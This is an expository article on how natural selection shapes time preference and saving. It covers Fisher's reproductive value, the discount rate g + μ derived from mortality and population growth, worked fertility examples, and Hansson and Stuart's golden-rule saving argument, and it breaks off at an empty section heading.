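# How natural selection sets time preference: evolutionary models of patience, from human savers to copyable AI agents

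## What it means for selection to set a discount rate

Time preference is the degree to which an individual values a benefit less because it comes later. Economists usually treat it as a given feature of a person's tastes. Since the 1980s a small number of biologists and economists have tried to derive it from natural selection instead. They argue that willingness to wait affects how many descendants an individual leaves, and that children tend to resemble their parents in it, so selection should push the discount rate towards a particular value. In the simplest models that value is the death rate plus the growth rate of the population. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare how several fields treat waiting and single out this derivation as what sets biology apart from economics and machine learning, where the rate is mostly an assumption.

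A farmer with a store of grain can eat it or plant it, and planting means a lean season followed by a larger harvest. If children inherit their parents' inclination to eat or to plant, which inclination spreads? *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (Galor and Özak, 2016) models a similar choice. Adults work for two periods. They can live off the land as it is, which yields the same output in both periods, or they can plant, which yields little in the first period and a lot in the second. They cannot store, borrow or lend. They have children in the second period, in proportion to their income in that period.

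For example, suppose living off the land yields 2 units in each of two periods, while planting yields 1 and then 8. Suppose also that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Relative to 1 unit, living off the land is then worth one doubling in each period, and planting is worth none in the first and three in the second. A person who gives the second period more than half the weight of the first will plant. Planters have four times the income when the children arrive, and so four times as many children. If they start as 1 per cent of the population, they make up about 72 per cent four generations later.

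This model shows which disposition spreads, but it does not yet give a discount rate. Food in the first period adds nothing to the number of children, and nobody dies while waiting for the harvest, so there is no selection against too much patience. Galor and Özak note that if people could choose among several investments, the most patient would eventually dominate the population. Selection can set a definite rate only if patience reduces the number of descendants in some ways while increasing it in others, for example because some planters die before the harvest or a hungry season makes births rarer. There can then be a degree of patience at which a little more would lose as many descendants as it gained.

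### Rates, factors and reversals

*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) sets out the vocabulary, which comes from economics. A discount function D(t) gives the weight that someone now puts on a unit of benefit t periods away, with D(0) = 1. The discount factor is the ratio of the weights at successive delays, D(t+1)/D(t). The discount rate, ρ, is the proportional speed at which the weight falls, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the discount factor. Someone who values a meal next year at 0.95 of a meal today has a discount factor of 0.95 and a discount rate of about 5.1 per cent a year.

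Under exponential discounting, the discount factor is the same for each period of delay. At 0.95 a year, a meal ten years away has a weight of 0.60, and one twenty years away has a weight of 0.36. Hyperbolic discounting starts steeply and then flattens. Its usual form is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. With k equal to 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of delay, but only a twelfth of its remaining value over the eleventh.

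Present bias is the broader name for discounting that is steeper over near delays than over distant ones. An extreme case is a person who gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. This person takes 10 coins today over 15 tomorrow, since 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 to them, but waits for 15 coins in thirty-one days rather than take 10 in thirty. Ericson and Laibson treat present bias as a special case of "present-focused preferences", a large class of models that give priority to present experience and need not involve inconsistency over time.

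The inconsistency is preference reversal, a change of mind that happens only because the rewards have drawn closer. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 must choose between 10 coins on day 10 and 15 coins on day 12. On day 0 the two are worth 0.91 and 1.15, so the discounter plans to wait for the 15 coins. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 5, so the discounter takes the 10 coins instead. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 a day prefers the 15 coins on both days. Cohen and colleagues explain that if the weight on a benefit depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals.

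Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), pointed out that a discount rate may depend on the individual's age rather than on the delay itself. Someone might discount at 6 per cent a year up to age 30 and at 1 per cent a year afterwards. At 20 this person discounts the next few years much more steeply than the distant future, and an experimenter could easily mistake the pattern for hyperbolic discounting. But a benefit at 33 has 0.86 of the weight of the same benefit at 28, whether the person compares them at 20 or at 28, so the preference between them cannot reverse. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, also derive time preference from age, with the same consequence. A discount rate that falls with delay therefore does not by itself show that an individual will go back on its plans.

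### Utility, goods and interest

People use the phrase "the discount rate" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Pure time preference is discounting of later utility as such, apart from any change in how much one will then have. The discount rate on consumption applies to goods, and it is usually higher, because people who expect to be richer later will get less out of an extra unit then. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate over how governments should value the future, connects the two through the Ramsey equation:

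discount rate on consumption = pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption

Here η measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. A 2005 French government report, cited by Greaves, set pure time preference at zero, η at 2 and growth at 2 per cent a year. The resulting discount rate on goods is 4 per cent. So one can discount goods quite heavily while caring about later welfare just as much as present welfare.

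The market interest rate, by contrast, is the price at which people can trade goods now for goods later. Each person can borrow or lend until their own discount rate on consumption matches it, so the interest rate alone reveals little about pure time preference. Suppose two people both face an interest rate of 3 per cent and have an η of 1. Both will discount goods at 3 per cent at the margin, but the one with no pure time preference will let consumption grow by 3 per cent a year, while the one with a pure rate of 2 per cent will let it grow by only 1 per cent.

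An evolutionary model gives a rate of exchange between particular things, such as food, survival or births, at particular ages, and we have to check which economic quantity that rate corresponds to. Rogers, for example, computes the rate at which selection would lead people to discount benefits to survival, and notes that it is closer to a discount rate on utility than to one on consumption.

### Fitness as a growth rate

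In these models, fitness is the long-run growth rate of a type, meaning all the individuals who share some inherited disposition. Small differences in fitness can make a rare type common. If a type starts with one member for every thousand others and grows by 1 per cent a year while the rest of the population stays constant, it will equal them in number after about 700 years. When generations overlap, fitness depends on the timing of births as well as the number of offspring over a lifetime. A population is in evolutionary equilibrium when no rare inherited variant grows faster than the prevailing type.

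Sexual reproduction complicates the calculation. Relatedness, r, is the chance that a relative carries a copy of an individual's rare gene. It is 1 for the individual itself, one half for a child and one quarter for a grandchild. Suppose a gene leads a mother to give up some of her own chance of survival to improve her daughter's. Ignoring the delay and any difference in their prospects of having more children, the gene breaks even only if the daughter's chance rises by twice as much as the mother's falls, because the daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying the gene.

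A type's long-run growth also depends on whether its members share the same risks, even when each individual's odds stay the same. Hail that flattens one farmer's field and spares the next is an idiosyncratic risk, while a drought that ruins every field in the region is an aggregate risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that individuals reproduce asexually and that in each generation an individual of some type has, with equal chances, an average of either half an offspring or two. If each individual's luck is independent, then in a large population half do well and half do badly, and the type multiplies by the average, 1.25, per generation. If all individuals share the same luck, the type doubles in good generations and halves in bad ones, so its long-run growth rate is zero.

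Robson and Robalino, who present the general form of this argument, also report a qualification by Robatto and Szentes, who found that the difference between the two kinds of risk disappears if births and deaths occur continuously at rates that do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson later found that the difference generally returns when fertility or mortality varies with age, as it does in people, and that idiosyncratic risk is then usually the better kind to face.

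### Rogers's principle

How does one get from growth rates to preferences? Rogers, building on work that Hansson and Stuart published in 1990, does it by comparing three marginal rates of substitution. A marginal rate of substitution is the amount of a later good that exactly makes up for losing one unit of an earlier good. What differs between the three is the sense of "makes up for":

- in preference, the individual is equally satisfied before and after the swap;
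- in exchange, the swap leaves the individual's wealth unchanged at market prices;
- in fitness, the swap leaves the long-run growth rate of the individual's type unchanged.

Rogers's principle is that in evolutionary equilibrium, the rate at which individuals are willing to trade present for future goods must equal the rate at which such trades leave fitness unchanged. Suppose a type grows equally fast whether its members get one measure of grain now or 1.10 measures next year. An individual who insists on 1.20 will refuse 1.15, which would have made the type grow faster, so a mutant that accepts such offers will spread. An individual content with 1.05 will accept 1.07, which slows the type's growth, so a more demanding mutant will spread. Only indifference at exactly 1.10 prevents mutants with higher or lower rates from spreading. The argument applies to small trades from a given starting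 point, and a starving farmer and a well-fed one may have quite different rates, in fitness as well as in preference.

Where there is a market, people trade until their rate in preference equals the rate in exchange, and then all three rates coincide. Unlike the first equality, this second one rests on how people ordinarily behave when they can borrow and lend. Rogers does not need credit markets to have existed while preferences were evolving, because selection could have fixed the preferences long before modern people borrowed and lent according to them.

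Robson and Robalino argue that selection could shape time preference among foragers, even though most of their food spoils if they do not eat it at once. They point out that hunter-gatherers move very large amounts of food between ages, since adults feed the young for many years, and that personal property such as bows and arrows allowed individuals to make small transfers of their own. Rogers points to choices of this kind earlier in evolution, since any animal that builds a nest or digs a burrow is putting off a benefit.

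### Calculation, genes and culture

The models predict that individuals make trade-offs as if they were maximising the growth rate of their type, but don't assume that anyone calculates descendants. Robson and Robalino give a reason why the underlying motives should concern food and similar goods rather than offspring. Suppose option A yields one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these odds. An individual who tries each option once, keeps whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. Individuals have too few births to learn much from them. Someone who inherits a taste for A chooses correctly every time, because that taste reflects the results of a great many ancestors' lives.

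Individuals can also inherit a disposition to adjust their patience to circumstances, rather than a fixed level of patience. If conditions change often enough and individuals can detect the changes, a type that adjusts will outgrow types that cannot. Robson and Robalino prove this for a simple case in which changes are rare enough for the population's age structure to settle between them.

Rogers expects a model of natural selection to predict less well where cultural transmission is important, but he thinks the loss may be small. He does not fully accept either the most common objection to such a model or a standard reply to it. The objection is that people learn patience from parents, schools and neighbours, so genes have little to do with it. The reply is that selection also shaped the capacity for culture, so people will tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway.

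A better reason not to regard the objection as fatal is that the growth argument requires patience to be inherited, but how it is inherited matters little. In Galor and Özak's model, parents who plant learn from the reward to be even more patient, and they pass the increased patience on to their children. Planters still take over the population, because they have more children and the children resemble them.

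Culture does change the numbers, however. The relatedness of one half between parent and child applies to genes, whereas a parent may teach a habit to every child or to none. And where people pick up their habits mainly from neighbours or admired strangers, a disposition can spread even if the people who have it leave no more descendants than others do. There is then no particular reason to expect a discount rate derived from births and deaths to describe those people.

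## The basic result: discount at mortality plus population growth

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher compared the birth of a child to the loan of a life, which the child repays by having offspring. He asked what interest rate would make the expected repayments exactly worth the loan, and the answer is the population's growth rate. Collins (2013), in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, notes that Fisher made this comparison more than fifty years before economists made similar arguments.

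Suppose an asexual individual can expect one offspring at age 20 and another at 30, after allowing for the chance of dying first. A lender who lent one unit and got back one unit after 20 years and another after 30 would earn about 2.8 per cent a year. A population of such individuals would also eventually grow at 2.8 per cent a year. If both offspring came at 20, the rate would be 3.5 per cent, and if both came at 30, it would be 2.3 per cent.

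The general form of this calculation is the Euler-Lotka equation:

∫ e^(−ga) l(a) b(a) da = 1

Here l(a) is the chance that a newborn survives to age a, b(a) is the rate at which individuals of that age have offspring, and the integral adds up the contributions of all ages. Only one value of g makes the total equal to one, and Fisher called that value the Malthusian parameter. According to *Another Way to Calculate Fitness from Life History Variables*, Euler solved the problem in 1760, Lotka rediscovered the solution in 1907, and Fisher was the first to apply it.

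Fisher saw that actual interest rates did not match population growth rates. Even in sparsely populated dominions, he wrote, populations did not grow nearly as fast as money earned interest. Populations could also shrink, whereas he supposed that negative interest rates were "unknown to commerce". Fisher was describing the arithmetic of growth in this passage and did not mention preferences, although Collins treats it as a result about time preference. Getting a discount rate from this arithmetic requires also assuming that individuals inherit ways of trading earlier births against later ones.

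### Reproductive value and the force of selection

Fisher also did the calculation for individuals who are already some way through life. Their reproductive value is the present value of the offspring they can still expect, discounted at the population's growth rate:

v(a) = [e^(ga) / l(a)] ∫ e^(−gs) l(s) b(s) ds, taken over all ages s from a onwards

Reproductive value measures how much an individual of age a contributes, on average, to the ancestry of future generations. Fisher calculated it for Australian women of about 1911, when the population was growing at roughly 1.2 per cent a year. It peaked between the ages of 18 and 19. It was lower at birth, partly because a girl might die before having children and partly because her children would be born later and so be discounted more for population growth. Without the discount for growth, the peak would have come at about 16.

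W. D. Hamilton's paper *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966) turned this kind of accounting into a theory of ageing. Hamilton worked out how much the growth rate changes when births or deaths change at a single age. A small rise in the birth rate at age a increases g in proportion to

e^(−ga) l(a) / T

where T is the generation length, the average age of parents at the birth of their offspring once the population's mix of ages has settled. For a small fall in mortality at age a, we multiply the same expression by v(a). Both quantities normally fall with age, so selection does less to remove a gene that does its harm late in life. Hamilton concluded that ageing is inevitable. That goes too far, as Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton´s indicators of the force of selection*, showed: under other assumptions about how mutations alter births and deaths, the force of selection can rise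 with age.

Hamilton's expression for births already contains the discount rate. With each year of age, the weight on a birth is multiplied by e^(−g), for population growth, and by e^(−μ), the chance of surviving the year, so it falls at the rate g + μ.

Even if nobody ever died, later births would count for less, because offspring born early have had time to produce offspring of their own. Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2015), in *‘Extrinsic mortality’ does not drive the evolution of senescence*, show that it is therefore a mistake to explain the decline, as people often do, by saying that few individuals live long enough for late effects to matter. If a population shrinks faster than its adults die, g + μ is negative and later births count for more. Wensink and colleagues mention a suggestion that the California condor breeds late because the species has been declining for thousands of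 years, but they doubt that populations usually stay in that state long enough for selection to act.

### Deriving the rate from two ages

*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) gives the simplest full derivation of the discount rate. In its model, every newborn survives to age one, then survives to age two with probability p, and dies after that. Each individual has one unit of food for its whole life, and uses x at age one and keeps 1 − x for age two. An amount of food y produces f(y) offspring, with diminishing returns. Reproduction is asexual, and offspring inherit their parent's choice of x.

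Let N(t) be the number of one-year-olds at time t. The next period's one-year-olds are the offspring of today's one-year-olds and of today's two-year-olds, who are the survivors of the previous period's one-year-olds:

N(t+1) = f(x) N(t) + p f(1−x) N(t−1)

Eventually the numbers multiply by the same factor, λ, in every period. N(t) is then λ times N(t−1), and N(t+1) is λ² times N(t−1), so

λ² = λ f(x) + p f(1−x)

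Different values of x produce different values of λ, and the type with the highest λ takes over. At the best x, moving a little food from one age to the other cannot raise λ. Shifting a small amount to age one adds λ f′(x) to the right-hand side and takes away p f′(1−x) for each unit shifted, where f′ is the number of extra offspring per extra unit of food. These must be equal, which gives

f′(x) = (p/λ) f′(1−x)

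The same condition describes someone who chooses x to maximise f(x) + (p/λ) f(1−x), with λ fixed at its highest attainable value. In other words, the winning type behaves as if it were adding up its births and giving those at age two a discount factor of p/λ. Since p = e^(−μ) and λ = e^g, the discount factor is e^(−(g+μ)), and the discount rate is

ρ = g + μ

Economists already knew about the mortality term. The economist Irving Fisher, who also published on the subject in 1930, had pointed out that people may discount a future reward because they may die before they get it. Robson and Robalino single out population growth as the new source of discounting. Robson and colleagues explain that an offspring born today can itself have λ offspring by the next period, so it takes λ offspring born then to equal one born now.

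### A worked example

Suppose fertility is the square root of the food used, so that f(x) = √x, and the chance p of surviving from age one to age two is 0.8. With d = p/λ as the discount factor, the best choice is x = 1/(1 + d²). Substituting this into the growth equation gives λ⁴ = λ² + 0.64, so λ is about 1.20. The discount factor is then 0.8/1.20, or about 0.67, and the winning type uses about 69 per cent of its food at age one. As rates per period, mortality is about 0.22 and growth about 0.18, and their sum is a discount rate of about 0.41 (calculated before rounding).

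A type that allows for the risk of death but ignores population growth has a discount factor of 0.8 and uses 61 per cent of its food at age one. It averages 1.281 offspring over a lifetime, the most possible in this model, against 1.276 for the winner. It still loses, because more of its offspring arrive late. Its numbers grow by 19.8 per cent per period, while the winner's grow by 20.1 per cent. If the two types start out equally common, the winner needs about 245 periods to become twice as common as the other.

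Multiplying everyone's fertility by 0.781 at both ages reduces growth to zero and raises the discount factor to 0.8. The best choice is then to use about 61 per cent of the food at age one. In a population of constant size, the type with the most offspring over a lifetime is also the one that spreads.

The rate g + μ, here 0.41, applies to births, which play the part of utility in this model. The discount rate on food is zero, because in the growing population an extra unit of food is worth the same at age two as at age one. Otherwise the individual would do better to divide its food differently. The Ramsey equation gives the same result. With square-root fertility, η is one half, and food consumption falls at a rate of 0.81 per period, so the discount rate on food is 0.41 − ½ × 0.81, or zero after rounding.

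Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, find a larger departure in animals that grow first and breed afterwards. While such an animal is growing, the rate at which it should trade energy now for energy later depends on how quickly investment in its body yields a return, much as with capital, and not on population growth.

The rate on births applies again when an animal chooses when to start breeding. Suppose that an animal that starts later has more offspring each year once it starts. Tannira and Bettencourt show that it should keep waiting while one more year would raise its yearly fertility by a larger proportion than g + μ. If the young and the adults die at different rates, μ here is the death rate of the young, because that is the risk the animal runs while it waits. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and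 juvenile mortality is 4 per cent, the animal should wait while each extra year raises its yearly fertility by more than 5 per cent.

### Any number of ages

To extend the derivation to longer lives, biologists use a Leslie matrix, a table of births and survival by age. Each row shows what one individual of a given age adds to the population a period later. For the winning type in the growing population above, the table is:

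| | One-year-olds next period | Two-year-olds next period |
|---|---|---|
| From each one-year-old | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| From each two-year-old | 0.55 | 0 |

Applying the table repeatedly gives the future population. If the population starts with 100 one-year-olds and no two-year-olds, the number of one-year-olds is multiplied by 0.83, then 1.37, 1.16, 1.22 and 1.20, and the factor settles at about 1.20. Any other starting mix leads to the same factor. This long-run growth factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix.

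Two eigenvectors go with it. One gives the mix of ages that the population settles into, here 60 per cent one-year-olds and 40 per cent two-year-olds. The other gives the reproductive value of each age. In the general version that Robson and colleagues give, where newborns too may die before age one, these values follow the rule

v(a) = f(a) + [p(a)/λ] v(a+1)

where f(a) is now the number of births at age a and p(a) is the chance of surviving from that age to the next. A one-year-old has a value of 0.83 + 0.67 × 0.55, or 1.20, and a two-year-old has a value of 0.55. Robson and colleagues show that an individual of any age makes the evolutionarily best choice by maximising its own reproductive value, which therefore serves as its utility function. It has to weigh only its births now against its value one period ahead. Mortality may differ from age to age, and the discount rate differs with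 it, but the part due to growth is the same at every age. All this assumes that newborns are alike, and reproductive value needs a broader definition when some parents give their young a better start than others.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, consider the case where the chance of survival, S, is the same at every age. If the population grows by a factor of λ each period, an individual needs λ/S births one period later to make up for losing one now, whatever its age and however many births it already expects. It therefore discounts exponentially at g + μ, the population growth rate plus the mortality rate. Robson and Samuelson describe an individual who delays a birth as falling behind the rest of the population at that rate, because the others keep multiplying while it risks dying. This version also assumes that individuals'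 risks are independent of one another, and shared disasters can push the discount rate higher.

### Counting descendants without a discount

The growth term applies even to someone with no bias against the future. Suppose someone cares only about what share of the population will be their descendants at some very distant date. An offspring born now has until that date to multiply. One born a period later has one period less, so its line will be smaller by a factor of λ. If λ is 1.2 and the date is 20 periods away, the first line will grow about 38-fold and the second about 32-fold. The total population at that date is the same in either case, so the shares differ by the same factor.

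Discounting each birth by λ for every period of delay is therefore the same as counting one's share of the far-future population with no discount. The choice of future date does not affect the comparison, provided the mix of ages has settled by then. Mortality is a separate reason to discount later births, because an individual may die before having them.

*Population growth in discrete time* (2023) explains that discounting for growth has the same effect as adding an extra chance of death, 1 − 1/λ per period, that is equal for everyone. In the worked example, this extra chance is about 17 per cent. Multiplying the 83 per cent who escape it by the real survival rate of 0.8 gives the discount factor of 0.67.

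### When deaths rise at every age

A more dangerous environment leaves the evolved rate of impatience, ρ = g + μ, unchanged if the added danger is equal at all ages and growth is free to adjust. An extra death rate of 2 per cent a year at every age raises μ by that amount and lowers g by exactly as much. Wensink and colleagues prove this from the Euler-Lotka equation. A death rate that is equal at all ages enters the equation only as part of a sum with g, and for given births and other causes of death, only one value of that sum satisfies the equation.

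The worked example can show this if we add deaths before age one. The square-root fertility and the single unit of food stay the same, but the chance of survival is now S both from birth to age one and from age one to age two. With S at 0.9, mortality is 0.105 and growth is 0.135. With S at 0.8, mortality is 0.223 and growth is 0.017. Both pairs add up to about 0.24, and in both cases the winning type uses 62 per cent of its food at age one.

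But no population can grow for ever, and the effect of danger on patience depends on what stops the growth. Suppose crowding cuts births by the same proportion at both ages until the population is constant. The discount rate then equals the mortality rate, which is 0.105 in the safer environment and 0.223 in the more dangerous one. The best share of food to use at age one rises from 55 to 61 per cent, so in this case greater danger does lead to greater impatience.

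If crowding instead kills individuals of all ages at the same rate, the discount rate stays at 0.24. A new danger shrinks the population, which reduces crowding until the total death rate returns to its previous level. Robson and Samuelson note that their analysis also applies to a population whose survival rate adjusts in this way.

When crowding limits births, deaths unrelated to age or condition matter to evolution, because growth is held at zero and no fall in g cancels the extra deaths. Wensink and colleagues are right that no strategy can avoid such deaths, but they go too far in suggesting that the deaths should therefore not matter under any measure of fitness. They themselves cite work by Abrams in which crowding affects some ages more than others, and there more deaths can speed up the evolution of ageing, slow it down or leave it unchanged.

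Population growth among human ancestors must have averaged close to zero, because even a slightly higher rate over 1.8 million years would have produced an impossibly large population, as Robson and colleagues point out. The basic result therefore predicts that people should discount at roughly their mortality rate. Among hunter-gatherers, estimated mortality is about 1 per cent a year for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds, but Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of people's actual discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent.

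## Selection on saving and the golden rule, 1990

The discount rates in the last section apply to one individual's births at different ages. A parent who saves for heirs makes a longer-term choice, because the benefit goes to the next generation or later ones. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, were among the first to work out how natural selection would shape that choice. They found that surviving lineages follow the golden rule, which means saving at the level that gives the highest sustainable consumption per head.

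They use a standard model of economic growth, in which people produce output with labour and capital and either consume it or add it to their capital. Individuals live for one period, so the only future they can provide for is their descendants'. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) describes the model's population as competing clans that may differ in how much they save, living in an environment that can hold only a limited number of people. "Malthusian" in the title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its means of support.

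### The golden-rule condition

A much simpler model than Hansson and Stuart's can illustrate the rule. Let k be capital per head, f(k) output per head, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. To keep k constant, people must replace what wears out, δk, and equip the extra members of a growing population, which takes gk. They can consume the rest:

c = f(k) − (δ + g)k

Consumption is highest when one more unit of capital adds exactly as much output as it costs to maintain. This is the golden-rule condition:

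f′(k) = δ + g

Suppose that f(k) = k^(1/3) and that δ + g is 0.05. Three saving rates then lead to these long-run results:

| Share of output saved | Capital per head | Output per head | Extra output per extra unit of capital | Consumption per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.0 | 2.00 | 0.083 | 1.60 |
| 33 per cent (one third) | 17.2 | 2.58 | 0.050 | 1.72 |
| 45 per cent | 27.0 | 3.00 | 0.037 | 1.65 |

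People who save 45 per cent produce the most, but so much of their output goes into maintaining capital that they consume less than people who save a third.

### Why the largest population wins

Higher consumption matters to selection only if it leads to more descendants. Suppose, still as an illustration, that people need 1.6 units of consumption each to replace themselves, and that their numbers grow above that level and shrink below it. Suppose also that they share a fixed amount of land, so output per head is (k/d)^(1/3), where d is population density, starting at 1. Each lineage works with its own capital. Growth is zero once the population has settled, so all of the 0.05 is now wear.

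A population that saves 20 per cent consumes 1.6 per person and stays the same size. If a few people join from a lineage that saves a third and has already built up its capital, they consume 1.72 on the same land, so their numbers grow. As the land fills up, everyone's consumption falls, and the 20 per cent savers drop below 1.6 and begin to die out. The new lineage stops growing when density has risen by 16 per cent, which brings its own consumption down to 1.6. At that density the 20 per cent savers would consume only 1.49 and the 45 per cent savers 1.53, so neither could grow in number.

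The winners end up no better off than the people they displaced, but there are more of them. Hansson and Stuart can therefore describe the outcome both as the golden rule and as the largest population the environment can sustain. Robson notes that the natural measure of a type's success is its growth rate when resources are unlimited and its long-run population when they are limited. The two measures agree in the illustration because crowding hurts every lineage in the same way, so the lineage that grows fastest at a given density can also bear the most crowding.

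### A lineage that starts to save

The new lineage in this example started with its capital already built up. A lineage that has to build up its own must first consume less. If it raises its saving rate from 20 per cent to a third, its consumption falls at once from 1.6 to 1.33 and takes about 32 years to return to 1.6. Suppose each extra 0.1 unit of consumption adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the lineage's population growth. After those 32 years, the lineage is 3.4 per cent smaller than it would have been at the old saving rate. It makes up the loss about 85 years after the change and then stays ahead, as its growth advantage approaches 0.12 per cent a year.

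Conversely, if a lineage in a golden-rule population cuts its saving to 20 per cent, it lives off its capital and consumes more than its neighbours for about 43 years. It then consumes less for good, and after about 120 years its lead in numbers has gone. Because the lineage would still appear to be winning after a single lifetime, the argument holds only if parents reliably pass on their disposition to save for several generations.

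Someone who gave equal weight to the satisfaction, or felicity, of every generation would also accept the 32 lean years, because the gain recurs in each later generation without end. In this sense, Hansson and Stuart's survivors act as if they maximised the undiscounted sum of felicity per head. A lineage that discounts later felicity at 2 per cent a year would stop adding to its capital when an extra unit yields 0.07, whereas a golden-rule lineage would continue until the yield fell to 0.05. The discounting lineage would save 24 per cent of its output and consume 1.66. It would lose to the golden-rule lineage because the population it could sustain would be about 7 per cent smaller.

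### Zero discounting or the growth rate

Accounts of the paper's result seem to conflict. Robson writes that selection leads to a zero rate of time preference, and mentions that a growth model he developed with Wooders, with several types of labour and capital, also leads to zero. But Chu and colleagues, and Collins (2013) in *Natural selection and saving*, write that Hansson and Stuart's individuals discount the future at the population's growth rate.

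Both are right, because one is a discount rate on goods and the other is a discount rate on felicity. Suppose reproduction is asexual and parents have an average of 1.2 children. A parent who gives up one unit of goods must earn a return of 20 per cent for each child to receive one unit. So the parent discounts goods at the rate of population growth, while giving equal weight to the felicity of an average member of each generation. When the population is constant, the discount rate on goods is also zero.

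Mortality, the μ in the basic result ρ = g + μ, drops out because heirs still receive the savings if the parent dies.

Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that the upper end of this range assumes that time preference evolves fast enough to reflect the growth of recent centuries. If it did, people should have become less patient as population growth sped up. Over the much longer period in which human populations barely grew, the model implies a rate close to zero.

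### When households lend or imitate

In the illustration, lineages do not trade. If they can hire out labour and capital to one another, a lineage's sustained consumption is its wage plus f′(k) − δ − g for each unit of capital it owns, where k is now the average capital of the whole population. In a population of 20 per cent savers, the wage is 1.33 and each unit of capital adds a net 0.033, so a rare lineage that owns 17.2 units per head can consume 1.91, which gives it a larger advantage than it had without trade.

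As such lineages spread, average capital rises and the return falls. At the golden rule the net return is zero, so more capital no longer raises the consumption a lineage can sustain. Beyond that point the net return is negative, and lineages with less capital do better. Selection therefore pushes the population's total capital towards the golden rule, but once it is there, rich and poor lineages do equally well.

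Varga and Vincze (2017), in *Saver types*, simulated a rougher kind of competition and got a different answer. Their 200 households each follow one of three rules. Prudent households aim for a fixed ratio of wealth to income, others spend what they expect to earn on average, and myopic households try to match the neighbour who consumes the most. Occasionally a household reconsiders its rule, and it is more likely to copy one that has given a neighbour high consumption. The strength of selection is how much the neighbour's consumption affects this choice. Varga and Vincze ran the simulation 20 times at each strength.

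Under the strongest selection, almost every household became prudent, and the economy accumulated on average 2.4 times the golden-rule amount of capital. Consumption was 23 per cent below the golden-rule level. Under intermediate selection, capital was 41 per cent below the golden-rule amount. The economy came closest to the golden rule when selection was so weak that success hardly affected which rule a household adopted. Consumption was then within 1 per cent of the golden-rule level.

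This does not refute Hansson and Stuart, because success in the simulation depends on recent consumption. A month's consumption loses half its influence in a little over a year, while the saver in the illustration above needed 85 years to come out ahead. The simulated households also face spells in which they can do only a tenth of their usual work, which gives them a reason to hold wealth that the 1990 argument does not need. But where people imitate whoever has lately done well, there is no reason to expect saving to follow the golden rule.

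### Harsh winters

Hansson and Stuart also predicted that preferences would differ between environments. As Collins explains their reasoning, a harsh environment makes each extra unit of consumption more valuable and keeps the population sparse. Each person then has more land, which makes their labour more productive. People also work more, which makes capital more productive and leads them to accumulate more of it. Harsh environments should therefore select for people inclined to work and save. Hansson and Stuart suggested this might be why people first escaped Malthusian conditions in regions with cold winters.

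In the illustration, if the consumption that people need to replace themselves doubles, the golden-rule population density falls to a quarter and capital per head doubles, but the best saving rate is still one third. A sparse population with a lot of capital per head is therefore not evidence that its members have inherited a stronger preference for saving.

Collins objects on historical grounds that better technology in a Malthusian economy usually leads to denser populations, not richer and sparser ones, and that the cold regions in question did become densely populated. The explanation could still hold if selection shaped people's preferences when they first settled there and those preferences have hardly changed since. But this is hard to reconcile with estimating the discount rate from population growth after 1500, which requires preferences to have adapted to much more recent conditions.

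### Saving in practice

The prediction fits modern economies poorly. Collins reports that saving rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden rule. Rates in Asian countries are closer to it, and some economists put them above it. Varga and Vincze cite research from the 1980s that found too little capital in the major economies. They also cite a 2013 manuscript in which Geerolf disputes this finding and argues that Japan and South Korea have accumulated too much.

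Saving rates are an awkward test, however. The one third in the illustration includes the replacement of worn-out capital, and in a constant population all of it is replacement. A country whose people save nothing beyond replacement could therefore still be at the golden rule. A better test is to compare the return on capital, after depreciation, with the economy's growth rate, which today includes growth in productivity as well as in population. By the golden rule, the gap Fisher noticed between interest rates and population growth means that people save too little.

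Saving rates also vary more than slow genetic change could explain. Varga and Vincze cite Akerlof and Shiller's figures, in which national saving rates range from below zero to a third, and the US personal saving rate fell from 10 per cent in the early 1980s to below zero in the early twenty-first century. A fall that large within about one generation must come mostly from changes in people's circumstances or culture.

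### From consumption to descendants

Actual saving may differ from the golden rule because of the model's assumptions, the most important being that people who consume more have more descendants. In *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, Collins, Baer and Weber (2016) object that Hansson and Stuart take this for granted and do not state how people divide their resources between consuming and reproducing. They offer two possible defences: consumption could include what parents spend on raising children, or it could attract mates. In a model by De Fraja, for example, women prefer men who consume conspicuously, so a man who maximises his consumption also maximises his fitness.

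Neither defence fits rich countries today, where people could afford many more children than they have. The evidence that Collins and colleagues review also goes against the idea that a small, wealthy family leaves more descendants in the long run. People with many siblings tend to have more children themselves, so the advantage of large families does not disappear in the next generation. A 1995 study by Kaplan and others found that men were having fewer children than would have given them the most grandchildren.

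The assumption is more plausible for populations short of food, where an extra meal could keep a child alive. Hansson and Stuart's model may therefore describe the conditions that shaped people's preferences, even though higher consumption no longer goes with higher fertility. Collins and colleagues compare these preferences to the taste for fat and sugar, which helped people when calories were scarce and now leads them to overeat.

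### Whether heirs keep the savings

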